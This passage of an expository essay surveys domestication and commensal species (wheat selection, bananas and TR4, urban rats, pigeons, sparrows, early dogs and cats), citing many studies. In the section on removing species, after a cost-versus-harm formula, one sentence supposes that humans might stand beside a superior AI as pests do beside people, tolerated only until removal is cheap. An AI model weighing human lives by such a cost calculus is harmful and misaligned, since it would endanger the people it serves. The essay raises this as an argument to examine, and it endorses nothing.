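Crops' share of land is much larger. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland in 2023, or 12 percent of the world's land, and twice as much permanent pasture. Farming as a whole covers more land than forest. Since 2001, cropland has grown by about 80 million hectares, mainly in Africa, while pasture has shrunk by 150 million.

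Cereal production rose 27 percent between 2010 and 2024, to 3.1 billion tonnes, mainly because of higher yields, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). In 2024, livestock supplied 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs.

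## How crops spread by being harvested

Wheat occupies more land than any other crop, although its wild forms are native only to southwest Asia, according to *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia*. Early farmers changed the plant by harvesting it and sowing part of what they gathered. Most researchers think that for a long time the farmers neither intended this change nor noticed it.

### Why harvesting favours ears that hold their grain

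An ear of wheat has a central stem, called the rachis, lined with spikelets that each hold one or more grains. In wild wheat the rachis is brittle, so the ear breaks up from the top down as it ripens. The arrow-shaped spikelets drop and work their way into the soil, out of reach of birds, rodents and ants.

A rare mutation makes the rachis tough, so the ripe ear stays whole. A wild plant with this mutation leaves almost no offspring, because animals eat the grain it fails to scatter. The mutation becomes an advantage in a harvested field, because cutting or pulling up a nearly ripe crop shakes many spikelets loose from the brittle ears, while the tough ears come away whole. If the farmer then sows part of the harvest on new ground, the next crop will have a larger share of tough-eared plants.

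Hillman and Davies were the first to measure the size of this advantage. They describe the work in *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, a Catalan account of research they published in English in 1990. In 1974 they marked out one-metre squares in Turkish stands of wild einkorn, a primitive wheat, harvested them by different methods and counted the spikelets they gathered and lost. Sickles and uprooting recovered a little over 40 percent of the spikelets from brittle ears. The same methods recovered nearly all the spikelets from tough ears, though Hillman and Davies had to substitute a cultivated wheat for these.

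Other harvesting methods did not have this effect. Most foragers on record collected wild grass seed by beating the ears over a basket, which gathers the loose spikelets and leaves the tough ears behind. Wheat harvested that way would stay wild indefinitely. Cutting a completely green crop favors neither kind of ear, because none have begun to break.

A small calculation shows how quickly the advantage builds up. If a harvest collects 40 percent of the brittle plants' grain and all of the tough plants' grain, it multiplies the ratio of tough to brittle by 100/40, or 2.5:

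ratio after *n* harvests = starting ratio × 2.5ⁿ

Hillman and Davies estimated that wild stands contained one tough-eared plant for every 2 to 4 million brittle ones. A crop that starts with one tough-eared plant in 2 million changes as follows.

| Harvests | Tough-eared plants per brittle plant | Tough-eared share of the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |
| 11 | 0.012 | 1 percent |
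| 16 | 1.2 | 54 percent |
| 21 | 114 | 99 percent |

The calculation assumes that tough-eared plants have tough-eared offspring, which is nearly true because wild wheat almost always fertilises itself. It also assumes that the mutant is already in the field, but one or two hectares hold enough plants for one to appear in a single season.

A farmer would have seen nothing unusual for the first ten years or so, because wild einkorn ripens unevenly and a tough ear looks like an unripe one. Hillman and Davies thought people could have noticed the tough ears once they made up 1 to 5 percent of the crop, and could then have finished the process in a few years by picking out those ears and sowing them separately.

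### Decades in the model, millennia in the ground

In Hillman and Davies's own computer model, the change took about 20 years at the advantage they had measured. People who cut their wheat greener would have lost less brittle grain, which would have slowed the change. If brittle ears lost only a tenth of their grain, it would have taken about 200 years, and the researchers suspected that the slower figures were more realistic. They called their measurements preliminary. Their attempt to repeat them in Cardiff with flint sickles failed because a wet summer kept the brittle ears from breaking, and they then sowed the next crop too late.

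Archaeologists can check the estimate because a spikelet that falls by itself leaves a smooth scar and one torn off in threshing leaves a rough one. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, found that tough-eared wheat appeared about 9,500 years ago and that brittle wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. They examined 804 ear fragments from four ancient villages in Turkey and Syria (Bower, 2006, *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*).

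Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, used such counts to measure selection. They took pairs of sites of different ages and calculated the yearly advantage tough ears would have needed to account for the difference in the counts. For wheat, this was about 0.1 to 0.4 percent, compared with 150 percent in the example above. At 0.3 percent, the increase shown in the table would take more than 6,000 harvests instead of 21.

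Their wheat evidence consists of only 504 identifiable fragments of einkorn and 672 of emmer, another early wheat, from a region of about 3.5 million square kilometres. At one of the oldest einkorn sites, 22 percent of the ears are tough, while some later sites have no tough ears. But barley, which left many more remains, also changed slowly.

One of several explanations researchers offer is that people were late to adopt the harvesting methods that favour tough ears. Allaby and colleagues found that selection grew stronger around 8000 BC, most clearly in the northern Levant, where sickles were becoming more common. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that sickles played only a minor part there, alongside plucking, uprooting and beating. The rarity of sickles does not show that people lacked such methods, though, because uprooting favours tough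 ears as much as cutting does.

Sowing habits could also have held the change back. Spikelets that fell during harvest would have reseeded old fields with brittle wheat, and farmers who left land fallow or topped up their stores from wild stands would have undone some of the selection. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* gives similar reasons for a similar gap in rice, which took almost 5,000 years to change, although simulations suggested it would take two centuries. It adds that people with plenty of wild food had little reason to farm intensively.

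Allaby and colleagues' last explanation is that a plant population can bear only so much selection in each generation, because selection works by some plants leaving fewer offspring than others. If harvesting and sowing favoured changes in dozens of genes at once, selection on each gene had to be weak.

The newest evidence supports the view that early cultivation was unlike later farming. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) studied two settlements in southern Jordan. Before about 8700 BC, the wheat and barley at both were still wild, and the weeds among them were kinds that grow on ground not tilled every year. By 7500 to 7000 BC, most ears at the one site with later remains were tough. Carbon isotopes in the barley grains suggest that better-watered plants grew bigger ones, although water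 accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size at the better-sampled site. Large grains at such early sites may therefore not show, as archaeologists had thought, that cultivation was changing the plant's genes.

These findings are compatible with the harvesting experiments. Hillman and Davies measured what one routine would do if farmers kept to it every year, and they said that other routines would have no effect. The archaeological record suggests that few early farmers kept to the routine they measured.

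### A dissent about the scars

Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, reject the view that domestication was slow. Emmer has two copies of the gene that makes its ears brittle. When only one stops working, the top half of the ear shatters and the bottom half holds, so a single ear can leave both smooth and rough scars. A changing mixture of scars might therefore reflect the weather or the harvest date instead of gradual evolution. Peleg and colleagues have also found half-brittle plants surviving in the wild. They suggest that foragers could have noticed these plants and deliberately chosen them for seed.

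This is a good reason to distrust exact percentages for emmer. It casts less doubt on the general picture, because barley has the best record of slow change and a single broken gene is enough to make its ear tough. Peleg and colleagues contrast the slow account with a model in which people domesticated wheat once, quickly and knowingly, in one small area. *A pangenome of tetraploid wheat reveals the genetic architecture underlying domestication* (2026) found that Persian wheat has tough ears because of a different mutation from other wheats of its group, which suggests more than one origin and so counts against the "once" in that model.

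Some farmers may have chosen their seed, but the calculation above shows that selection didn't depend on it. Selection requires only a difference in how much grain each type contributes to the next sowing.

### Maize and the loss of independence

Domesticated wheat, which has tough ears, does badly without people. Hillman and Davies point out that its grain constantly falls beside the tracks between fields, threshing floors and barns in the Near East, yet it has not established itself in the wild there.

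Maize has gone further and can hardly sow itself, though people have carried it to every inhabited continent. Its wild ancestor, a Mexican grass called teosinte, bears a few grains in hard cases that separate and fall when ripe. Maize holds several hundred bare grains on a solid cob wrapped in husks. If nobody picks the cob, it drops whole, and any grains that sprout come up in a dense clump and compete for light and water. *Cereal Domestication and Evolution of Branching* describes how maize also lost nearly all of its ancestor's side branches, largely through changes in a few genes.

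### Did the crops use people?

The mutations that toughened the ear "suited the farmer rather than the wild plant", in the words of *Evolution and origin of bread wheat*. Several well-known writers have instead described farming as something that crops did to people.

In *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), the archaeologist David Rindos treated farming as coevolution, in which two species each change in response to the other, as flowering plants and their insect pollinators do. He argued that agriculture could arise without anyone foreseeing it. In his account, people protected and spread the plants that fed them, and the groups that relied on those plants grew larger and carried them to new places.

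The journalist Michael Pollan popularized the idea in *The Botany of Desire* (2001). While planting potatoes near an apple tree full of bees, he wondered how different a gardener's role was from a bee's. The book follows four plants that spread by satisfying human desires: apples for sweetness, tulips for beauty, cannabis for intoxication and potatoes for control over nature. Pollan made clear that the plants did not intend any of this.

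In *Sapiens* (2014), the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that wheat and a few other plants "domesticated Homo sapiens, rather than vice versa". Wheat needed cleared ground, water, weeding and protection from pests, so people gave up foraging, worked harder and settled beside their fields. Harari argues that the average farmer ate worse than the average forager, while wheat spread across the world.

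Much of this is right. A plant can gain from a relationship without wanting anything, and both sides did change. Allaby and colleagues describe the human changes as mainly cultural, consisting of new tools and techniques that people taught one another, while the plants changed genetically. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models the process mathematically and also treats it as benefiting both the plants and human populations.

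The claim that wheat manipulated people is a figure of speech. Biologists call an inherited way of reproducing a "strategy", and a tough ear is one in that technical sense. But having a strategy in the ordinary sense means comparing possible actions, expecting results and being able to change course, none of which applies to wheat. The tough ear became common because of past harvests, and the plant would go on producing it if the harvesters left.

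People, by contrast, could stop cultivating cereals. At Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee about 23,000 years old, wild cereals show more rough scars than botanists would expect in nature. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* takes this as a sign of small-scale cultivation that did not last, after which the change in the plants probably disappeared. Harari could answer that later farmers were less free, since a village whose population had grown by farming wheat could not return to foraging without starving. That is a fair point about any one generation, but farmers could still switch to another crop or breed a different wheat, while wheat had no comparable way to change its relationship with people.

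Wheat therefore supports step 2 of the argument from domestication, because it multiplied by being useful. But it offers little guidance to a species that can plan, because wheat became useful only as plants with brittle ears left fewer descendants in the fields over many harvests, until almost no such plants remained.

### Bananas and the cost of uniformity

Selection can also remove the genetic diversity that a crop needs to survive new diseases. The bananas in international trade are an extreme case. They have no working seeds, so growers multiply them from shoots or tissue culture. Each variety therefore consists of near-identical copies of one plant, and a disease that can kill one copy can kill them all.

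Until the 1950s the main export banana was Gros Michel. A soil fungus, *Fusarium*, then ruined plantations across Central America, and the fruit companies replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, which resisted that strain. Cavendish now makes up about 47 percent of world banana production, by an FAO estimate, and nearly all exports. Another strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4 (TR4), kills Cavendish too. It can survive in soil for decades, and growers have no cure for an infected plant.

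TR4 has now reached Ecuador, the largest banana exporter. The first case, in El Oro province, became known in September 2025, according to the local newspaper Diario Correo. The authorities confirmed a second case there in July 2026 and began a nationwide contingency plan (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). Growers asked for stronger precautions before the arrival of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings floods to coastal Ecuador (ABC Color, 2026, *Bananeros de Ecuador piden reforzar medidas contra plaga Fusarium*). In an August interview, a specialist warned of failures in containment and said El Niño could speed TR4's spread (Zumba, 2026, *Freddy Magdama*).

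By late September both outbreaks were still being monitored, and Ecuador reported 96.75 percent compliance on the farms it was checking (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). That figure measures what farmers are doing, not how far the fungus has spread underground.

Growers exported Gros Michel bananas for decades, but they switched to Cavendish, a resistant variety, after a fungus ruined the Gros Michel plantations. Breeders are already looking for a replacement for Cavendish.

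## Rats, mice, pigeons and sparrows: species that thrive without being wanted

People have spent centuries poisoning and trapping rats, house mice and house sparrows and blocking up their holes. These species have still spread about as far as wheat and bananas, which spread because people planted them. This is why step 2 of the argument from domestication includes species that humans could not keep out.

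### What people provide without meaning to

Commensal animals live in houses, barns, grain stores and refuse. According to Bendová, Piálek and colleagues (2020) in *How being synanthropic affects the gut bacteriome and mycobiome*, these animals gain more food at more predictable times, fewer predators, and a way to spread beyond their original range. Buildings also protect them from heat and cold. But they risk being killed by people and catching diseases from people and other animals nearby. They also come to depend on human habits, which can change.

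Chemical traces in old bones give some idea of how well town rats ate. Guiry and Buckley (2018), in *Urban rats have less variable, higher protein diets*, studied the bones of 86 brown rats that lived in and around Toronto between about 1790 and 1890. A heavy form of nitrogen becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, so a rat that eats more meat has more of it in its bones. The town rats had more of this nitrogen than the country rats and differed less from one another, because they could count on rich leftovers while country rats ate whatever they could find. By the researchers' measure, the range of diets was over four times as wide in the country.

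People also carry commensals to new places. Ships brought black rats and house mice to the coasts of Africa, often centuries ago. In Senegal, both have since spread inland with roads and trade. Granjon, Artige and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing space between native and invasive small mammals*, set traps inside buildings in 49 Senegalese towns and villages. Black rats and house mice made up 55 percent of the roughly 3,160 animals caught.

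### House mice before farming

Lior Weissbrod of the University of Haifa and his colleagues found that house mice moved in with people about 3,000 years before farmers began storing grain. Archaeologists had long assumed that the mice came only after grain storage began. The team's 2017 paper, *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers*, concerns the Natufians, who lived in what is now Israel and Jordan. They hunted and gathered their food, but built small stone settlements and stayed in them for a season or more at a time.

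Science News' *How the house mouse tamed itself* describes a comparison of 372 mouse teeth from five sites, dating from 200,000 to 11,000 years ago. The teeth are about a millimetre long, and small differences in their outline distinguish the house mouse from a wild relative, *Mus macedonicus*. At the settlement of 'Ain Mallaha, house mice largely displaced the wild species about 15,000 years ago, when people stayed for long periods. About 12,000 years ago people began to move around more, and the wild mice took over again for roughly a thousand years. By the time farming began, house mice made up 80 percent of the mice, according to Archaeology's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming*.

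Weissbrod looked for a present-day parallel in southern Kenya, where he trapped 192 spiny mice of two species in and around the settlements of Maasai cattle herders. One species made up 87 percent of the mice in the settlements but only 45 percent of those elsewhere. The Maasai store little grain, and Weissbrod told Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* that they had no strong feelings about the mice. Their neighbours, who farm and store grain, talked about how to get rid of the mice.

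House mice needed a settlement to be big as well as long-lived, according to a larger study. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal* (Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues, 2020) identified 829 mice from 43 sites, mostly by tooth shape, since only 15 yielded usable DNA. Among Natufian sites, house mice turned up only in the largest and longest occupied. The species had reached Cyprus by boat about 10,800 years ago, but it did not follow the first farmers into Europe. Those farmers lived in small villages without shared grain stores, and in the southern Balkans wild mice already lived around their houses. House mice reached eastern Europe about 6,500 years ago, as settlements there grew, and the Aegean about 4,000 years ago, as Bronze Age shipping expanded. Divers have found a house mouse's jaw in the cargo of a ship that sank off southern Turkey late in the Bronze Age.

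### What suits an animal to this life

Most species cannot live this way. According to *Small Animals, Big Impact*, probably fewer than 250 of about 2,000 rodent species have become pests. Ancient Near Eastern towns had fewer kinds of small mammal than the countryside did, and *Ancient Urban Ecology Reconstructed from Archaeozoological Remains of Small Mammals* concludes that most of the small mammals living in them were house mice and shrews.

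The animals that succeed tend to breed fast, which lets them replace the ones people kill. *Source Areas as a Key Factor Contributing to the Recovery Time* notes that city pigeons can breed at six months old and at any time of year. They also eat almost anything, though their ancestors lived on grain. Small size helps a mouse or a rat live inside a wall and travel in a sack. Some species were already suited to buildings because of where they lived before. *Effectiveness of Gel Repellents on Feral Pigeons* points out that the pigeon's ancestors lived on sea cliffs, and city pigeons use ledges and statues in the same way.

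It is harder to say how much fear helps these species. Weissbrod suggested that house mice did well partly because they were less afraid of people than other mice were. But brown rats are extremely wary of anything new. They will avoid an unfamiliar food for days or eat only a little of it, which makes them hard to poison.

These animals may also have evolved since they began living among people. *Genetic Adaptation in New York City Rats* (Harpak, Garud and colleagues, 2020) analysed the genomes of 29 brown rats from Manhattan. The researchers looked for long stretches of DNA that many of the rats shared almost unchanged, which can mean that a useful mutation spread recently and carried neighbouring DNA with it. Some of the strongest candidates lay near genes involved in diet, metabolism, movement and the nervous system. Most of the same stretches varied normally in nine rats from Harbin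 in northeast China, near the species' presumed home, so the changes probably happened after the two populations separated.

The evidence is only suggestive. The team's model of evolution without selection fitted the genomes badly, so they picked out the most extreme stretches of DNA, some of which could have arisen by chance. They had no country rats for comparison and could not say that city life had caused the changes. None of the 29 rats had any of the known mutations that protect against warfarin, New York's main rat poison from the late 1950s until the 1970s.

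### Black rats after the fall of Rome

Black rats came from South Asia and were living throughout the Roman Empire by the first few centuries AD. They were rare beyond its northern border, probably because they depended on its crowded towns and regular grain shipments. From the fifth century their bones become scarce in northern and western Europe. They reappear in the ninth and tenth centuries at trading towns such as York in England and Birka in Sweden.

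A shortage of bones might only mean that archaeologists had not found them, so Yu, Jamieson and colleagues (2022) analysed ancient DNA in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions*. They recovered full nuclear genomes from 36 ancient rats, and mitochondrial genomes, which pass from mother to offspring, from 67. North of the Mediterranean, rats from before and after the gap fell into two distinct genetic groups. A new population had largely replaced the old one between the sixth and tenth centuries. The medieval rats still got about 8 percent of their ancestry from western European rats of the Roman period, so some of the old population had evidently survived. Yu and colleagues think this most likely happened in France or Iberia.

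Researchers could not tell which of three possible causes explained the rats' decline. Roman trade and town life had collapsed, the climate cooled in the sixth century, and a plague that began in 541 probably killed rats as well as people. Like the rats, grain weevils came to the northern provinces with the Romans, disappeared and returned in the Middle Ages. Weevils don't catch plague, so plague is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but cold weather or the loss of grain shipments could have harmed both species.

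The black rat's second period of success in Europe ended differently. Its numbers fell after the eighteenth century, most likely because it could not compete with the newly arrived brown rat. European towns still had as much food and shelter for rats as before, but brown rats now took most of it.

### Rats in sixteen cities

In *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (2025), Richardson, McCoy and colleagues examined public complaints and inspection records from 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States, over periods of 7 to 17 years. Reports of rats rose significantly in 11 cities, with the strongest trends in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St. Louis.

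Cities that had warmed more, had less greenery or were more crowded tended to have stronger upward trends in rat reports. A city's wealth made no measurable difference. Five factors together accounted for 66 percent of the variation, but with only 16 cities, five unrelated factors would account for about a third of it on average by chance. The researchers suggest that warmth gives rats a longer season for feeding and breeding. If so, reports should have risen most in winter, but they did not.

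Rat complaints have closely matched trapping results in the few cities where researchers have compared them, including Chicago and Barcelona. But complaints show only whether rats are becoming more common, and cities rarely do proper surveys. Global figures are worse, since even the mammal census left out rats and house mice. Published estimates of feral pigeon numbers range from 165 to 330 million. The study that estimated the world's wild birds at 50 billion, with an enormous margin of error, ranked house sparrows as the most numerous species, at about 1.6 billion.

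Estimates of the damage are no better. Richardson and colleagues quote a figure of US$27 billion a year for rats in the United States, which comes from the ecologist David Pimentel. Earlier versions of his estimate multiplied an assumed number of rats by an assumed US$15 of damage per rat. We can safely say little more than that commensals are extremely numerous and costly.

### Pigeons, once kept and now mostly tolerated

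City pigeons descend from domesticated birds. People began keeping rock doves thousands of years ago and bred them for meat, carrying messages, and later racing and show. Birds that escaped or were no longer wanted founded the flocks now found in most of the world's cities. Few people there still have a use for them, but many feed them.

Feeding by people matters a great deal to pigeons. Tang, Low and colleagues (2018), in *Human activities and landscape features interact to closely define the distribution*, counted pigeons at 400 points across Singapore, where nobody races them and traders rarely import them. The best predictors of high numbers were tall buildings and deliberate feeding. But the feeding data came from about 7,000 reports to government agencies, and people may be more likely to report feeding where pigeons are already a nuisance.

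An experiment in Barcelona avoids that problem. *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* describes a year-long campaign to persuade residents of two districts to stop feeding the birds. Pigeon density fell by 40 percent in both districts but did not change in a third that had no campaign. The remaining birds were in poorer condition.

Killing pigeons has worked much less well. The Swiss city of Basel shot and trapped 100,014 of them between 1961 and 1985 without any lasting fall in numbers, according to the animal-protection site Wild beim Wild (2026). That is about 4,000 a year, roughly a fifth of the later population of about 20,000. Survivors raised more young, and birds from elsewhere moved in. *Nicarbazin-Based Fertility Control for Urban Pigeon Management*, a 2026 review, reports the same pattern in other European cities.

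Basel then set up lofts, where staff can swap eggs for dummies, and discouraged people from feeding the birds. *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* reports that the population halved to about 10,000 within 50 months and attributes this to a ban on feeding. But according to Bluewin's *Only eight fines issued so far for feeding pigeons in Basel* (2024), the present ban took effect only in July 2020, so persuasion probably did more than the law. Its effect seems to have faded, since the city now says that residents feed pigeons very often, and campaigners have collected signatures for halving the population again.

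Barcelona now feeds its pigeons maize coated with a contraceptive. Barcelona City Council's *Number of feral pigeons halved with a contraceptive treatment* says their numbers have halved in the treated areas since 2017 and risen 11 percent elsewhere. Nobody in these cities proposes getting rid of pigeons altogether, and even the Basel campaigners want to keep 3,000 to 4,000.

### When people remove a species

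Humans could kill any particular rat or pigeon they set out to kill. Whether they remove a whole population depends roughly on a comparison of costs:

remove the animals if *C* < *H*

Here *C* is the cost of killing or catching all the animals and keeping others out, and *H* is the harm they would do if they stayed. When *C* exceeds *H*, people tolerate them or keep their numbers down. If control is cheap, people also have less reason to remove the animals, because *H* includes only the harm that remains after control.

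In a city *C* is very high. The last few rats are the hardest to find, and any that survive breed quickly. Rats from an untreated street soon move into a treated one, so every landlord and restaurant would have to take part. Poison also kills the owls and hawks that eat poisoned rats. New York used far more rat poison in 2019 than in 2014, but Richardson and colleagues found that rat sightings rose throughout that period. An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced the city's rats. Richardson and colleagues conclude that most cities will probably never eradicate rats, and recommend removing their food and shelter to reduce numbers to a level people will tolerate. New York began requiring bins in place of rubbish bags in some neighbourhoods in late 2023, and early figures suggested fewer complaints there.

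The Canadian province of Alberta had a much easier task, and keeping rats out of it costs far less than getting them out of New York would. Brown rats spreading west across the prairies reached its eastern border in 1950. Mountains protected the province to the west, few people lived to the north, and rats could not survive a prairie winter away from buildings. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on farms in a strip about 600 km long and 29 km wide along the Saskatchewan border. They have destroyed any rats found there ever since, and the province also bans pet rats. A few rats still arrive on lorries and trains, and in 2012 a colony turned up in a rubbish dump at Medicine Hat, but the species has never become established across the province.

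On remote islands *C* is lower still, because the sea stops new animals from arriving. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopter crews dropped poisoned bait over the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, in the South Atlantic. Glaciers divided the island into separate areas, so the team could clear them one at a time. The project cost about £10 million, and a survey in 2018 found no rats. A similar operation against mice on Gough Island in 2021 failed, and people saw a mouse there within months. But Dena Spatz and colleagues reviewed 1,550 attempts to remove introduced animals from islands and found that 88 percent had succeeded.

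The island cases also show that *H* need not be economic. The rats on South Georgia did almost no economic damage, but they ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds, and people cared enough about the birds to pay for the rats' removal. *C* can also change. Satellite navigation lowered it by letting pilots cover a whole island without leaving gaps. An animal that survives only because removing it is too expensive is therefore safe only until someone finds a cheaper method. Humans might be in the same position beside a superior AI.

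The condition assumes that people judge *C* and *H* correctly, which they sometimes don't. In 1958 the Chinese government told the whole population to kill sparrows, mostly tree sparrows, because they ate grain. People banged pots to keep the birds flying until they dropped from exhaustion. But sparrows also eat insects, and with so few left, insect pests multiplied. By 1960 the government had replaced sparrows with bed bugs on its list of pests.

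### The house sparrow's decline

The house sparrow has also declined sharply in Europe, though no government there ran a campaign like that against it. The ornithologist Max Nicholson counted 2,603 in London's Kensington Gardens in 1925. A count in 2000 found eight. Across the European Union, the population has fallen by about 247 million, or roughly half, since 1980.

The early losses are the easiest to explain. Horses spilled oats from their nosebags and left undigested grain in their dung, and city sparrows lived on both. Cars and lorries replaced the horses in the first decades of the twentieth century, and sparrows became scarcer in city centres. In the countryside, farmers later sealed their grain stores and left less stubble standing over winter.

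Researchers still disagree about why sparrow numbers have fallen steeply in cities since the 1980s. They have blamed cats, sparrowhawks, polluted air, paved gardens and repaired roofs with no gaps to nest in. A shortage of insects is among the best-supported explanations. Adult sparrows live mainly on seeds but feed insects to their chicks, and Kate Vincent found that many chicks in Leicester nests starved, especially where parents had brought them mostly plant food. Will Peach and colleagues then tested whether more insect food would help by supplying mealworms to sparrow colonies in suburban London for several breeding seasons. Many more young left the nest, but the number of breeding adults hardly rose, so something else must have been limiting the adult population, at least in London. Daria Dadam and colleagues later found bird malaria in most of the London sparrows they tested, with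 heavier infections among young birds in shrinking colonies. Their evidence is a correlation, and birds already weakened by hunger might carry more parasites.

Most of these suspected causes are things people did for reasons unrelated to sparrows, such as buying cars, insulating roofs and paving over front gardens. Deliberate attempts to reduce sparrow numbers had little success. English villages paid for dead sparrows for centuries, and some still had sparrow clubs to kill them in the early 1900s, yet the bird stayed common. In 2002 conservation groups added it to Britain's red list of threatened birds, and people now put up nest boxes for it.

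## Dogs and cats: species kept because people like them

Most dogs and cats in rich countries do no work. People keep them for company and pay for their food and medical care, often for more than ten years. Dogs began living with hunter-gatherers during the last Ice Age, long before anyone farmed. Cats came later, to settlements whose grain stores attracted mice.

### The oldest dogs

Dogs descend from grey wolves, but nobody knows where or when the first wolves began living with people. Estimates range from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. Two genetic studies published together in March 2026 strengthened the evidence for the later end of that range.

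*Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identified a dog that lived about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in central Turkey, the oldest dog confirmed by nuclear DNA. Archaeologists relying on bones alone had taken several older animals for dogs, including one from Belgium about 34,000 years old. DNA showed that these were wolves from populations now extinct.

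By 14,300 years ago, very similar dogs were living at Pınarbaşı and at Gough's Cave in England. The people at the two sites differed in ancestry and culture, so human groups had probably passed dogs to one another. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a 14,200-year-old animal from Switzerland was a dog. It shares ancestry with later dogs across the world, so Europe's first dogs did not come entirely from a separate domestication.

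These dogs lived close to people. Marsh and colleagues report that people at Pınarbaşı buried puppies in the same area as their own dead. Chemical traces in the puppies' bones suggest that their mothers ate fish, which people there probably caught in nets. At Gough's Cave, someone pierced a dog's jawbone after it died. The people there also engraved human bones, made cups from skulls and probably ate their dead, so it is hard to infer affection from the way they treated the dog.

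### Scavengers or adopted pups

The most widely held account is that dogs took the commensal route. Wolves came to hunting camps to eat scraps, the least fearful did best, and people only later noticed that these animals were useful as guards and hunting partners. The rival account is that people took wolf pups from their dens and reared them. It goes back to the scientist Francis Galton, who noted in 1865 that hunting peoples all over the world caught young animals and raised them as pets.

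Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, argues against the first account because people would not have left enough food for wolves. Ice Age people lived at densities of about 2 to 12 per 100 square kilometres, and a breeding wolf needs up to 3 kg of meat a day. To feed a pack of six wolves, each person in a camp of 25 would have had to throw away about 0.7 kg of edible meat a day. Recent hunting peoples have also been careful not to waste the animals they kill. Serpell adds that wolves that lose their fear of people are dangerous. Between 1987 and 2000, four wolves attacked people in Algonquin Park in Canada, and all had been taking food from campers.

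Another objection is that natural selection would have needed too long to turn scavenging wolves into dogs. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues tested this in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (2025), using a computer simulation of about 500 animals competing for wild food and human scraps over 15,000 years. With the standard settings, the population split into a tame group and a wild one in 74 percent of runs, after a median of 8,030 years. It never split unless females preferred mates about as tolerant of people as they were. The amount of human food was among the settings that mattered most, which gives Serpell's objection more weight.

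The adoption account has problems too. Archaeologists have found little evidence of pet-keeping from the period, and hunters would have needed spare meat for the pups. People can't live on lean meat alone, because the liver can process only so much protein, so Maria Lahtinen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that hunters may have had lean meat left over in Ice Age winters.

*The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023) draws a parallel with Australia, where Aboriginal people raised dingo pups as companions. Most of these dingoes returned to the bush to breed when they matured. This shows that people with no farms and no interest in breeding animals adopted wild pups, but that adoption can go on for a very long time without producing a separate tame population.

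Serpell's figures make it unlikely that camps fed whole packs all year, though wolves could have hunted most of their food and scavenged the rest. If wolves came as scavengers, people tolerated dogs before they valued them, but affection may have come first if people adopted pups.

### Cats, mice and ships

Cats descend from the African wildcat. Someone in Cyprus was buried with a cat about 9,500 years ago, but domestic cats reached Europe from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago, according to *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* (2025), in which De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues analysed 87 ancient and modern cat genomes. Archaeologists had long supposed that early farmers brought tame cats to Europe from the Near East.

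Joris Peters, one of the researchers, says in SNSB's *Later than expected* that wildcats probably settled in North African ports and grain-growing villages because of the rats, mice and fishing waste. They may then have crossed the Mediterranean as mouse hunters on grain ships (Dunham, *Domestic cats haven't been around as long as we thought*, 2025). LMU's *Later than expected* (2025) estimates that there are now about a billion cats.

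Catching mice was not enough to make a cat domestic. Yu Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that leopard cats, a small wild species, lived around Chinese villages for some 3,500 years before disappearing from them. Domestic cats arrived from the west a few centuries later.

### The gaze experiment

In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues in Japan proposed that dogs gain human care partly through oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. Discover's *Dogs use their gaze to make you love them* describes their first experiment, in which 30 owners each spent half an hour in a room with their dog. The team measured oxytocin in the urine of both before and afterwards, and found that it rose most in the pairs where the dog had gazed longest at its owner. They found no such effect in 11 hand-raised wolves, which seldom looked at their owners' eyes.

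In the second experiment, Nagasawa's team sprayed either oxytocin or a placebo into the noses of 27 dogs. According to Boing Boing's *Eye-to-eye contact with your dog enhances bonding by upping oxytocin, says science* (2015), female dogs given oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and oxytocin then rose in the owners, who had received none. The team concluded that gazing and oxytocin reinforce each other between dogs and humans, and that this loop evolved during domestication.

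The second part of that conclusion is weak. In a commentary with the same title as the study, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data from the first experiment. Oxytocin tended to rise in women but not in men, whichever animal they owned, and women made up 82 percent of the dog owners but only 55 percent of the wolf owners. The commentators also tested directly whether gazing worked differently in dogs and wolves, and found no significant difference. The sample was also too small. Even if a wolf's gaze had the same effect as a dog's, a study of 11 wolves would miss it 71 percent of the time.

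Fiset and Plourde (2015), in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, pointed out that all the dogs were adults and could have learned that gazing brings rewards. They were also astonished that a member of the research group took part with his own two dogs.

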